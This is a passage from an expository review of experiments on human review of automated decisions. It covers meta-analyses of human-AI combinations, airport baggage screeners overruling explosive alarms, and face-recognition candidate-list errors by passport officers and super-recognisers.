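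The choice of test items also matters, because an experiment that includes extra machine failures gives human reviewers more to correct than they would find in normal use. Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but drew 10 of the 30 items from groups on which it did much worse, which helps explain its 73% score. On an ordinary mix of bird images, an AI with 90% accuracy would probably have beaten people who scored 81%, which would have put the task in the other column of the table.

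### What people did in these experiments

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, like a checkpoint officer who sees every bag with suspicious items marked by the software. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the experimental setups in all 74 papers. The supplement to their preprint counts only 2 of the 370 results as coming from systems that acted unless a person vetoed the action. The pooled results therefore provide a lot of evidence about AI advice but almost none about this second arrangement, known as having a person on the loop.

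Only three experiments divided the task between person and machine in advance:

- In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on the features it used to assess patients, and the AI then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, against 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI.
- In another, an AI classified the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and passed the rest to a person. Accuracy was 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
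- In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had written. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 that people achieved alone.

The pooled effect of dividing the work, compared with people or AI alone, whichever did better, was +0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so these experiments don't show whether it helps. The image experiment is still relevant because it resembles a checkpoint design where the belt automatically diverts high-scoring bags and the officer checks only the weaker alarms. Dividing the work in that experiment gave better results than the AI alone, even though the AI was better than people, a situation in which the usual arrangement tends to fail.

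The results also vary widely. *I*², the share of variation that sampling chance doesn't explain, was 97.7%. The reported variance implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss of 0.23, so the result at a particular checkpoint could be far from the average. In 140 of 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy, people and AI together did better than either alone.

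Some of the variation follows the type of task. Combinations lost 0.53 on tasks with a yes-or-no answer, the closest match to confirming or rejecting an alarm, but showed no clear gain or loss when people chose among several categories. On tasks where people created something, such as text, the estimate was positive but uncertain. The average was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, and showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no visible difference. These are comparisons between different experiments, so the differences between task types may reflect something else, such as how much better the AI was than the people.

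### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger and colleagues think the average is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little opportunity to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Participants typically had one session and no practice, saw a median of 30 cases, and were not told whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback, and those conditions supplied 98 of the 370 results.

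With feedback, combinations of people and AI scored 0.12 above the better of the two working alone; without it, they scored 0.17 below. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak. The gap was wider when people also saw explanations of the AI's answers, with combinations scoring 0.30 above the better of the two with feedback and 0.31 below without it. People may find an explanation convincing whether or not the answer is right, and feedback gives them a way to find out.

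The gain of 0.30 comes from only 24 results, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues say that their findings are correlational and call for experiments that test feedback directly. They did find some support in three experiments with published case-by-case data, where participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

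Security work often lacks those signals. An officer who searches a flagged bag learns whether the alarm was true, but one who dismisses the alarm usually does not, and a weapon that gets through may never be discovered. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning, so a checkpoint would have to create feedback deliberately, for example by planting test items.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

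The studies pooled in 2024 predate most research on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Among them, the average effect of combining people and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, rose from −0.56 in papers published in 2020 to +0.11 in those published in 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues took this as a possible sign of progress.

The newer evidence doesn't continue that rise. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53, but did worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing outlying experiments reduced this loss to 0.20.

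Only 171 of the 1,955 results, or about 9%, included a measurement of the AI alone. The other 91% show whether AI helped people, but not whether people helped the AI. The experiments that measured people, AI and both may differ from the others, so the loss of 0.35 may not apply to the others.

Dividing the work between people and AI looks better here than in the earlier pool. Experiments in which they handled different parts of a task showed better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

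Another reason for caution is that AI agents searched for the papers, judged them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, but they call this a sanity check and ask for larger independent audits. A second agent from another developer agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. A bigger limitation for monitoring is that the pool covers experiments on generative systems and excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it offers little direct evidence about baggage scanners or collision sensors.

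### When the automation stops working

An average over all cases can hide what happens on the few occasions when a machine fails. A 2014 meta-analysis treats those failures separately. It covers 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over more of the work or a later stage of it, where the stages run from acquiring information to carrying out an action.

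The analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated the ranks with performance. Correlations range from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (+0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and the operator had to do the task by hand (−0.34). More automation also went with poorer situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening (−0.29). The harm was most likely where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. At the checkpoint, this would mean moving from marking a suspicious shape to telling the officer which bag to pull out.

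These correlations show the direction of the trade-off, but not how many errors it leads to. A designer would also need to know how often the system fails and how bad each failure is. The comparison is also limited to degrees of automation with an operator present. A fully automated checkpoint has no officer to take over, so an out-of-practice officer could still be better than none.

Breakdowns of this kind also differ from the errors that matter most in threat detection. The operator has to take over when a system stops, but nothing appears to have gone wrong when a scanner clears a bag with a pistol in it. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data from such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think simple and complex systems differ in kind.

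### Rare events and costly errors

Neither pool focused on rare threats. The 2014 experiments are closer to real monitoring in one respect, because they include operators who supervise an automated process. Only 3 of the 370 results in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 collection came from a simulated baggage-screening task, and all 370 came from laboratory or online settings in which people had a single task. An officer at the hypothetical checkpoint would see one weapon in 10,000 bags. At that rate, a participant who judges 30 bags has about a 0.3% chance of seeing one. Thirty cases are also too few to reproduce a long shift or the habit of dismissing alarms after thousands of false ones.

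Overall accuracy is a problem even for the clearest pooled finding, because when threats are rare, whether the person or the machine is "better alone" depends on the measure. The checkpoint's disconnected alarm would be more accurate overall than an officer who finds 80% of the weapons but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless bags. A real machine might miss fewer weapons than the officer but raise more false alarms, in which case neither is better on both counts.

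A referee raised a related point about an early draft, which used a different measure. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the referee argued that people insist on human involvement in high-stakes work because they worry about rare errors and unusual cases, not average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues responded by adding a passage accepting that it may be worth keeping a person alongside a more accurate and cheaper AI if the person reduces the number of rare but very harmful errors. They suggested measures that weight each type of error by its expected harm.

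That answers the objection in principle, but the referee assumes that people catch those errors, and the pooled scores can't show whether they do. One reviewer could make 40 extra minor mistakes in a thousand cases and prevent one death, while another makes the same 40 mistakes and also misses the fatal error. Their overall accuracy would be almost the same.

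## Experiments with airport baggage screeners

Baggage screening supplied only 3 of the 370 results in the 2024 pool, but it has its own research literature, and many of the participants are professional screeners. Most of these experiments bear on whether officers should be allowed to overrule the machine's alarm or whether every bag that sets off the alarm should be searched.

### Hold bags and cabin bags

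Airports already use alarm-only review on a large scale, out of the passengers' sight. Suitcases bound for the hold go through a scanner that looks for explosives, and officers then inspect the ones that raise an alarm, as CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026) describes. (CASRA is a Zurich research centre that also provides training and certification for screeners.)

Cabin bags are harder to leave to the machine because passengers can reach them during the flight. Screening must therefore also find weapons such as knives, which are harmless in the hold and which explosives detectors don't look for, so officers at most checkpoints still view every image. Manufacturers expect that to change once software can reliably find weapons too. Smiths Detection's *Next major advance in checkpoint security* presents alarm-only viewing, in which officers see only the images the software flags, as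 proven for hold bags and coming soon to checkpoints. a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, a trade-press article, quotes a similar description from the industry. Neither source gives error rates for alarm-only viewing.

Where officers view images of every cabin bag, an explosives alarm can lead to a search in two ways. With *on-screen alarm resolution*, the software draws a red frame around the suspicious area and the officer decides whether the alarm is right. With an *automated decision*, every flagged bag goes to a second officer, who opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. Only the decision to search is automated, and the first officer still checks all the images for guns, knives and any bombs that the software missed.

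How accurately officers judge flagged bags depends partly on how they can view them. CASRA gave 51 professional hold-baggage screeners 256 images, half of which contained a bomb. One group saw each bag from two fixed angles, while the other could rotate it in three dimensions and slice through it. The image quality was the same. The 3D group found more of the bombs without raising significantly more false alarms, and the 3D view helped most with cluttered bags. In the break-even rule, a better view would lower *r*<sub>T</sub>, the share of true alarms that the reviewer dismisses. But a person decided in both groups, so the experiment can't show whether human review improves on the machine's decisions.

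### When officers may overrule the alarm

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which screeners from two international airports worked without a detector, with on-screen alarm resolution, or with an automated decision. People and machine together detected threats best with the automated decision. It also sent slightly more harmless bags to be searched, but the researchers considered the increase acceptable in operation.

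The benefit of a detector depended on the target and on the officer's experience. An assembled bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and wires, which officers learn to recognise in training. A bare block of explosive has none of these parts and often looks like a harmless organic mass, but a passenger could add them after the checkpoint. Experienced officers found assembled bombs well without a detector, while those with less than a year in the job gained a lot from one. Sterchi's doctoral thesis, *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage* (2019), reports that detection of bare explosives improved only when officers could not overrule the alarm.

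Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger then varied the detector in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020). They had 122 airport screeners search simulated cabin bags for guns, knives, assembled bombs and bare explosives, with on-screen alarm resolution. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) describes the three simulated detectors. The d′ values below are calculated from the hit and false alarm rates.

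| Simulated detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Positive predictive value | Alarms that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of current machines | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Switched on for one bag in four | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 32% |

The first two detectors have the same ability and differ only in their threshold. The third is the same as the first but is used on a quarter of the bags.

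Screeners acted on roughly the same share of alarms as were true, but these were not always the same alarms. At a positive predictive value of 0.3, a perfect screener would also act on 30% of alarms, but would pick all the true ones. With the 20% false alarm rate, the screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which Hügli and colleagues call a strong cry-wolf effect. The dismissals weren't random, because screeners followed true alarms more often than false ones, but on the hardest targets they had little information besides the alarm.

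Suppose the first detector flags bare explosives at its overall rate of 86%. Of 100 blocks, it would flag 86, and the screeners would let about 43 of those through. Even if they spotted all 14 that the detector missed, the pair would stop only 57. The second detector, with nobody allowed to overrule it, would stop 60 and send 5% of harmless bags to be searched. Sorkin and Woods's approach favoured a more sensitive machine where a person checks the alarms. That advice fails here because the screeners dismiss so many correct alarms.

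The same scepticism avoided many searches, because screeners cleared most of the first detector's false alarms. Their overall false alarm rate was about the same as that of the groups whose detectors raised a quarter as many false alarms. CASRA regards searching 20% of all bags as impractical, while simulations suggested that checkpoints could search 5% without more staff.

By contrast, screeners and detector together found between 79% and 88% of assembled bombs in all three conditions, including the one where the detector flagged only 21%. In that condition, most of the bombs would have got through if officers had not viewed the unflagged bags. CASRA therefore recommends that officers keep viewing every image, but that they send every flagged bag for a search whenever the positive predictive value is below 0.5.

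That condition will almost always hold at a real checkpoint. CASRA estimates that 1% to 2% of images show an explosive, and nearly all of those are tests or simulations. At that rate, even a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate would have a positive predictive value of only 15% to 27%. In effect, the recommendation removes the first officer's power to dismiss any explosives alarm.

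### Bombs inside laptops

Many airports now let passengers leave their laptops in their bags, which shortens the queue but makes the X-ray images harder to read. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli (the Hügli of the 2020 experiment), Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested how this affects professional screeners. The 98 screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs, all hidden inside laptops or other electrical devices. One group saw the devices in separate trays and had no bomb detector, a second saw them in trays and had a detector, and a third had the detector but saw the devices inside packed bags. The detector flagged 75% of the bombs and had a false alarm rate of 9%.

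With the trays, screeners who had the detector found more bombs than those without it, but they also raised nearly twice as many false alarms. Detection fell again with the packed bags. In both cases, screeners using the detector found fewer bombs than it had flagged. They dismissed 42% of its true alarms for devices in trays and 54% for those in bags.

Huegli and colleagues recommend searching every flagged bag. They did not test that arrangement, but their figures allow an estimate of it:

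| Devices | What happens to alarms | Bombs found | Harmless bags searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| In trays | Officer decides on screen | 54% | 9% |
| In trays | Every flagged item searched | 85% | 18% |
| In bags | Officer decides on screen | 39% | 4% |
| In bags | Every flagged bag searched | 80% | 13% |

The estimate assumes that officers would treat unflagged bags as they did in the experiment and that a search finds every bomb. On those assumptions, officers who can overrule the alarm miss 30 to 40 more bombs in every hundred and avoid searching about 9% of harmless bags.

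The break-even rule depends on how many times likelier an officer is to reject a false alarm than a true one. That ratio was 9.5 for the invented officer, but 2.1 for these professionals with trays and 1.7 with bags. If one bag in 10,000 held a bomb, searching every flagged bag would take about 2,800 extra searches for each extra bomb stopped with trays, and 2,300 with bags. Real bombs are far rarer than that. At one in ten million, each extra bomb stopped would take millions of extra searches, and the case for the automated decision would depend on how little a search costs and how many people a bomb can kill. Huegli and colleagues don't put a monetary value on either.

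Screeners also missed most of the bombs that the detector failed to flag, 60% of those in trays and 82% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to overreliance on the absence of an alarm, the omission form of automation bias. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence on dismissed alarms, because each screener saw only four unflagged bombs, and a bomb inside a laptop in a full bag is hard to see whether or not a machine has cleared it.

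### A frame in the wrong place

An alarm can also be wrong about where the threat is. In a *miscue*, the red frame surrounds something harmless while the real threat lies elsewhere in the same bag. An officer who correctly judges the framed item harmless may then clear the bag.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each judged 534 images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Of these, 64 showed a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The detector looked only for explosives. It flagged 48 of the bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms, and the groups differed in where the wrong alarms fell:

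- In the first group, all 32 were on harmless bags.
- In the second, all 32 were miscues, half on bags with a gun and half on bags with a knife.
- The third group had 16 of each kind.

The two groups with miscues missed more knives than the group without them, by about 8 percentage points. Huegli and colleagues call this difference small in statistical terms but substantial for security. The effect on guns was weaker and less consistent, probably because guns are larger and easier to recognise. Bomb detection stayed between 90% and 93% in all three groups, and neither response times nor false alarms differed significantly.

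One possible explanation is that people stop searching once they have dealt with the frame. Medical researchers have found similar effects with computer marks on breast X-rays. But the third group did at least as badly on knives as the second, although only a quarter of its knives came with a misplaced frame, compared with half in the second. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the second group adapted. For them, a wrong alarm always meant that there was a weapon elsewhere in the bag, so they had a reason to keep looking. With a real detector, a wrong alarm doesn't always mean this, so the third group is more realistic.

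This result strengthens the case for automated decisions, because a bag with a misplaced alarm would be searched even if the first officer did not look outside the frame. Huegli and colleagues recommend either diverting flagged bags automatically or clearly instructing officers to send every flagged bag to a search. The benefit depends on how the second officer searches, since someone who only swabs the bag for explosives could clear it with a knife still inside.

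### Graded alarms and a 93% reliable aid

All these detectors gave a yes-or-no alarm. In principle, a machine that also reports its confidence should help more. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found the opposite in one condition of an experiment on subway security. Zhou recruited 21 graduate students and analysed 18, in groups of six whose detector was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Everyone worked with three kinds of alarm:

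- A binary alarm labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe".
- A graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for cases where the machine was less confident.
- An "automated decision" hid the bags that the machine judged safe and left the student to check the rest. In the terms used here, that is alarm-only review: the machine's verdict was final for the hidden bags, and the student decided about the others.

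With the binary alarm, students and detector together did better than the detector alone at every level of reliability, but the gain in d′ shrank from about 70% at the lowest level to 11% at the highest. With the graded alarm at 90% reliability, students and detector together did much worse than the detector alone, with a d′ of 1.87 against 2.56. With an evenly balanced threshold, that corresponds to a drop from 90% correct to about 82%.

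Zhou argues that the extra grades confuse people when the machine is nearly always right. If so, the advice to have machines report low, medium or high confidence may not apply to very accurate machines. But six people are too few to settle this, and the exclusions are another reason for doubt. Zhou removed one participant for scoring below the detector, reasoning that he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions, but a comparison of people with machines has to count people who do worse than the machine.

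The data on alarm-only review are weaker still. Zhou left it out of the performance analysis because hiding images changes the task, and compared it with the other alarms only on the students' trust. They rated it highest at 90% reliability, but only one of 15 statistical tests on the ratings found a difference between alarm types. Trust ratings also may not predict behavior. Among the screeners who looked for bombs in laptops, the ratings had no significant correlation with following the detector. The experiment's design does determine how many items alarm-only review hides. With 30 forbidden items in 100 bags, the 70% detector hides 9 from the student and the 90% detector hides 3.

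*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) compares people's performance with statistical models of how they might combine their own judgement with an automated aid's output. Participants looked for a knife in colour X-ray images, with and without a 93% reliable aid that displayed its result as text. Their results came closest to the least efficient model considered, in which a person defers to the aid at random half of the time. Under that model, someone who is right in 80% of cases alone would be right in 86.5% with the aid, compared with 93% if they always agreed with it.

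The result held across three experiments that varied when the advice appeared, how certain participants were of the target, and how often a knife was present. Participants also used the aid much less efficiently than people had in earlier experiments with abstract signals. Searching a cluttered image seems to make advice harder to use well, so the models' ceilings probably overstate performance in real screening even more than in simpler laboratory tasks.

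Software that highlights guns and knives raises the same problems. CASRA has run an eye-tracking experiment to test how much correct highlighting helps screeners, whether they do worse when the software misses a weapon, and whether they concentrate less with the software than without it. Eye movements could show whether an officer who missed a knife never looked at it or looked but didn't recognise it. CASRA promised to report the results once it had analysed the data.

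### Fictional threats in live work

An officer may work for years without seeing a real bomb, and people who rarely encounter a target become more reluctant to report one. The standard countermeasure is *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and then gives the officer feedback on their response. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), many countries require it. Together with covert tests, it raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2% to 4%.

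The projected images serve as both practice and assessment. Under European Union rules, many airports retrain officers who detect too few of the images, and those officers must pass a test before they screen again. The images also provide some of the feedback that Berger and colleagues found missing from most experiments, but only about the fictional threats.

Screeners' hit rates on projected threat images are typically between 80% and 90%. Riz à Porta and colleagues found a rate of 88% at one European airport, and asked 51 of its screeners to rate 600 projected images for realism. After correction for the way the sample was drawn, 34% of the images showed either a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images in which the system projected a threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it projected one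 onto a bag. Screeners who recognise the fakes can score well without being equally good at finding real weapons, so the 88% may overstate how often they detect real ones.

When threats are rarer, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fall, which in the simplest model of signal detection leaves d′ unchanged. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, show that X-ray screening doesn't follow that model. They reanalysed an experiment in which 31 security officers worked under normal instructions and under instructions to report threats more readily. Under the second instructions, d′ fell, although the officers' ability presumably hadn't changed.

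The likely reason is that threats vary in difficulty more than harmless bags do. The bell curve for threats is then wider than the one for harmless bags, and a measure that allows for this is

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\bigl[z(\text{sensitivity}) - s\,z(\text{false alarm rate})\bigr]$$

where *s* is the standard deviation for harmless bags divided by that for threats. With *s* at 0.6, the measure stayed constant under both instructions. A second experiment with 124 officers put *s* at about 0.5.

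An officer might find 90% of threats with a 20% false alarm rate in a test full of weapons, then become less willing to flag bags at a checkpoint where weapons are rare, wrongly flagging only 2% of harmless ones. If *s* is 0.6 and ability stays the same, the hit rate drops to about 71%, so misses nearly triple. Yet d′ rises from 2.1 to 2.6, as if the officer had improved, while *d*<sub>a</sub> stays at about 2.2. Comparing people and machines by d′ can mislead in the same way when their thresholds are very different.

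Screeners' performance doesn't necessarily fall during a long session. Sterchi reports that screeners in a quiet room away from the checkpoint inspected images for an hour without a decline, though they reported more distress than colleagues who took a ten-minute break after every twenty minutes. The screeners who worked the full hour did better than Mackworth's watchkeepers, but noise or queues at a checkpoint might change that result.

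### From the simulator to the checkpoint

These experiments have an advantage over most of the pooled ones because professional screeners judged realistic images under time limits that airports use. They give good grounds for expecting officers to dismiss some true alarms on targets they can't recognise, but are much less informative about how many alarms officers would dismiss.

Threats were far more common in these experiments than in real screening. The share of images with a prohibited item was 12.5% in the laptop experiment, 24% in the miscue experiment, 30% in Zhou's experiment and 50% in the comparison of 2D with 3D images. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm in real work because threats are rarer there. The cry-wolf effect should also grow if officers keep becoming less willing to act on alarms as the positive predictive value falls, but no participant in these experiments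 worked through months of alarms without a real bomb. Threat image projection might slow this decline in willingness by giving officers some alarms worth acting on.

The detector's performance in these comparisons is also partly assumed. In the laptop and miscue experiments, X-ray experts placed the red frames by hand to give the simulated detector the intended hit and false alarm rates. "Better than the detector alone" therefore means better than a simulation with rates modelled on real equipment. A real detector has weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, and its hit rate on new kinds of bomb could be lower than its certified rate.

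The estimates for the automated decision also left out errors in the search itself. The second officer, who opens the flagged bags, is also a human reviewer and would find nothing in almost all of them. If the first officer stops taking alarms seriously after thousands of false ones, the second officer could too. A hand search and a trace test provide information that isn't in the X-ray image, which is a strong reason to expect them to work better than a second look at the screen, but an airport would need to measure how often they miss something.

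Most of this evidence comes from one network of researchers around Adrian Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, a company that trains people to read images. Several of the studies used CASRA's simulators. But the researchers' central finding goes against the company's interest, since they advise taking a decision away from the people it trains. The knife-search experiments and Zhou's, which used different participants and tasks, also found that people made poor use of good advice.

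Better scanners are also changing the trade-off. CASRA wrote in 2021 that some updated detectors already combined hit rates above 80% with false alarm rates below 10%, and that 3D scanners might soon get false alarm rates below 5%. With fewer false alarms, searching every flagged bag takes less work, and the first officer contributes less by rejecting false alarms. But a lower false alarm rate alone doesn't justify hiding the images of unflagged bags from screeners. In the miscue experiment, the detector failed to flag a quarter of the assembled bombs, and the screeners, who could see every image, found most of those.

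## Experiments in face matching and camera surveillance

Baggage screeners dismissed many true alarms on bare explosives because the X-ray images gave them little information. Facial recognition alarms are also hard to review, because the faces nearly always belong to strangers. People are very good at recognising their friends and relatives, but the average person gets 10% to 30% of answers wrong in standard face-matching tests with strangers, according to Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*.

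### From a photograph to a list of lookalikes

Facial recognition software does two jobs. At a passport gate it makes a *one-to-one* comparison, checking whether the traveller matches the photo in the passport. In a *one-to-many* search it compares one image, the *probe*, with every face in a database. In both cases the software finds the face in the image and turns it into a vector, a row of numbers that describes the face. Two faces with similar vectors get a high similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, usually by deciding how many false matches are acceptable, and the software treats any score above it as a match.

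A one-to-many search produces a *candidate list* of either everyone who scored above the threshold or a fixed number of the highest scorers. A reviewer then decides which candidate, if any, is the person in the probe image. This is alarm-only review, because the reviewer never sees the people the software left off the list.

Suppose the threshold is strict enough that only one pair of strangers in 100,000 gets through. A search of a database of a million people still returns about ten of them:

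$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 10$$

In a database of ten million faces, the same threshold returns about 100 strangers. The person in the probe image appears alongside them if they are in the database; otherwise, every candidate is wrong.

Two people picked at random usually differ in age, sex or face shape, and almost anyone can tell them apart. The ten strangers on the candidate list are the people, out of a million, whom the software rated most similar to the probe. A reviewer who does well on random pairs may therefore do badly on a candidate list.

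### Passport officers and candidate lists

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of possible matches made up of real passport photos. The Australian Passport Office uses facial recognition to find people who apply for a second passport under a false name. For each applicant in the experiment, the software searched more than a million passport photos and returned the eight most similar. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked lookalike with an earlier photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that none of the eight was the same person.

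| Group | Number of people | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners, who investigate suspected fraud | 7 | 69% |
| Passport officers, who check lists as one of many tasks | 24 | 48% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 48% |

Passport staff who use the software make about 60 such checks a day, yet the ordinary officers did no better than people who had never done the job. Someone who answered "none of them" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the officers, without catching a single fraud. The examiners did better because they chose the wrong person less often. When the applicant was on the list, they answered "none of them" about as often as everyone else, so they would have accused fewer innocent people but missed about as many matches.

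In an earlier experiment, people who searched for a face among ten photos made errors 30% of the time. Those photos were taken on the same day, while the passport photos were taken several years apart, and ageing makes it harder to see that two pictures show the same person. But ageing can't explain errors on lists without a photo of the applicant, and those lists were just as hard. White and colleagues attribute these errors to the lookalikes, which the software had selected from a far larger pool than researchers use when they choose by hand.

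Participants also did slightly better with non-Caucasian applicants than with Caucasian ones (52% against 48%), the reverse of what most studies find. White and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but they offer a possible explanation. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software may have found closer lookalikes for Caucasian applicants because it had more faces to choose from.

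The researchers conclude that human review halves the accuracy the software achieves in benchmark tests, though this is a rough estimate. In one such test, a search of 1.6 million police photos, the algorithm put the right person among the top eight about 90% of the time. The researchers shuffled the order of the candidates, so participants couldn't tell which face the software had ranked highest. Half of the lists contained a match, while by one estimate only 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer who checks 60 lists a day would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

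White and colleagues also had no machine-alone arm, because a list of eight faces isn't a decision. To automate the check fully, the passport office would need a rule such as "reject the application if the top candidate scores above the threshold", and the study didn't test one.

### How much reviewers differ

Individual passport staff varied widely, judging between 20% and 85% of the lists correctly, and their scores were unrelated to how long they had worked there. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, had already found the same pattern when officers compared photos with people standing in front of them. On average, the officers accepted 14% of the fraudulent photos, but some officers were very accurate, and neither experience nor training explained the difference.

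A few people, known as *super-recognisers*, have an exceptional natural ability with faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) compares seven of them with forensic examiners and students on two tests:

| Test | Super-recognisers | Examiners | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these two images show the same person? | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| Is this person on the candidate list, and which one? | 76% | 69% | 46% |

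*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* finds no statistically clear difference between super-recognisers and examiners, which is unsurprising with such small groups. All three groups did much worse on the lists than on the pairs. Part of the gap comes from the format, since a list has nine possible answers and a pair has two, and the images also differed. Still, a manager who hires reviewers based on a pair test should expect many more errors when they work with lists.

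Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, compared people's judgements of facial similarity with those of algorithms. Nearly 4,000 people took a standard face-recognition test, and the comparison covered six commercial and open-source systems, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). High scorers judged faces much as the algorithms did. Roddel (2026), in *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, reports that they agreed with the algorithms at least 15% more often, depending on the system. With some systems, agreement also depended on whether the faces were Black or white.

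Dobolyi argues that the average person may be no better than a given algorithm, and sensibly recommends, as White and colleagues had, that organisations test their reviewers as they would test software. But a reviewer who judges faces exactly as the algorithm does will usually be right and still miss its errors, because the same lookalikes will fool both. The candidate-list results are more useful for judging whether reviewers catch such errors, because software had chosen the faces. Super-recognisers did better than students on those lists but still got about a quarter of them wrong.

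### When the reviewer knows the machine's answer

Reviewers usually know what the software has concluded before they look at the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how this affects them. They showed volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces and asked how certain they were that each pair showed one person. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another person. For each pair, half of those who saw labels saw "same person" and half saw "different people", so the labels contained no information. The results cover 343 people.

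| Label | Matching pairs accepted | Non-matching pairs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 |

The differences in d′ are within the margin of error. The "same person" label instead shifted the criterion, making volunteers more willing to accept a match. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, had found a similar effect and suspected that labels distract people from the faces. If so, d′ should have fallen clearly, and it didn't. The label's supposed source, computer or person, also made no difference, although more of the volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications.

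In alarm-only review, every pair is labelled "same person". On these figures, a reviewer who knows this would accept a quarter of the false matches, compared with about a fifth for one who doesn't.

Carragher and colleagues describe what looks like the opposite problem, people overruling an algorithm that is right. They reanalysed data from 101 people who judged 84 pairs of faces without help and another 84 with a simulated algorithm that was right 97.6% of the time. With the algorithm's help, participants' accuracy rose from 76% to 85%, which cut their errors per 84 pairs from about 20 to 13. The algorithm alone made 2, so at least 10 of the 13 errors came from people overruling a correct answer. In a new experiment with 160 participants and an algorithm that was 95% accurate, people again improved but on average stayed below the algorithm, though a few reached 100%.

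People who trusted the algorithm more also gained more from it. In the reanalysed data, participants who said they would rather work with a computer next time improved by 13 percentage points, while those who preferred a human partner improved by 6. The researchers had asked about this preference after the task, so a good experience with the algorithm could have caused it. The new experiment also measured trust before the task, and participants with more trust still gained more.

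So do people follow the machine too much or too little? Howard's volunteers shifted their criterion by about 0.22 standard deviations between the two labels. The right shift for a worthless label is zero. For an algorithm that is right 95% of the time on matching and non-matching pairs alike, the formula behind Meyer and Kuchar's model gives a person with a d′ of 1.4 an ideal shift of

$$\frac{2 \ln(0.95/0.05)}{1.4} \approx 4.2$$

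A shift of 0.22 is too large in the first case and far too small in the second. The volunteers could not know how good the labels were, and someone who did know might shift further. But if reviewers shift their criterion only modestly however good the machine is, that would explain both sets of results.

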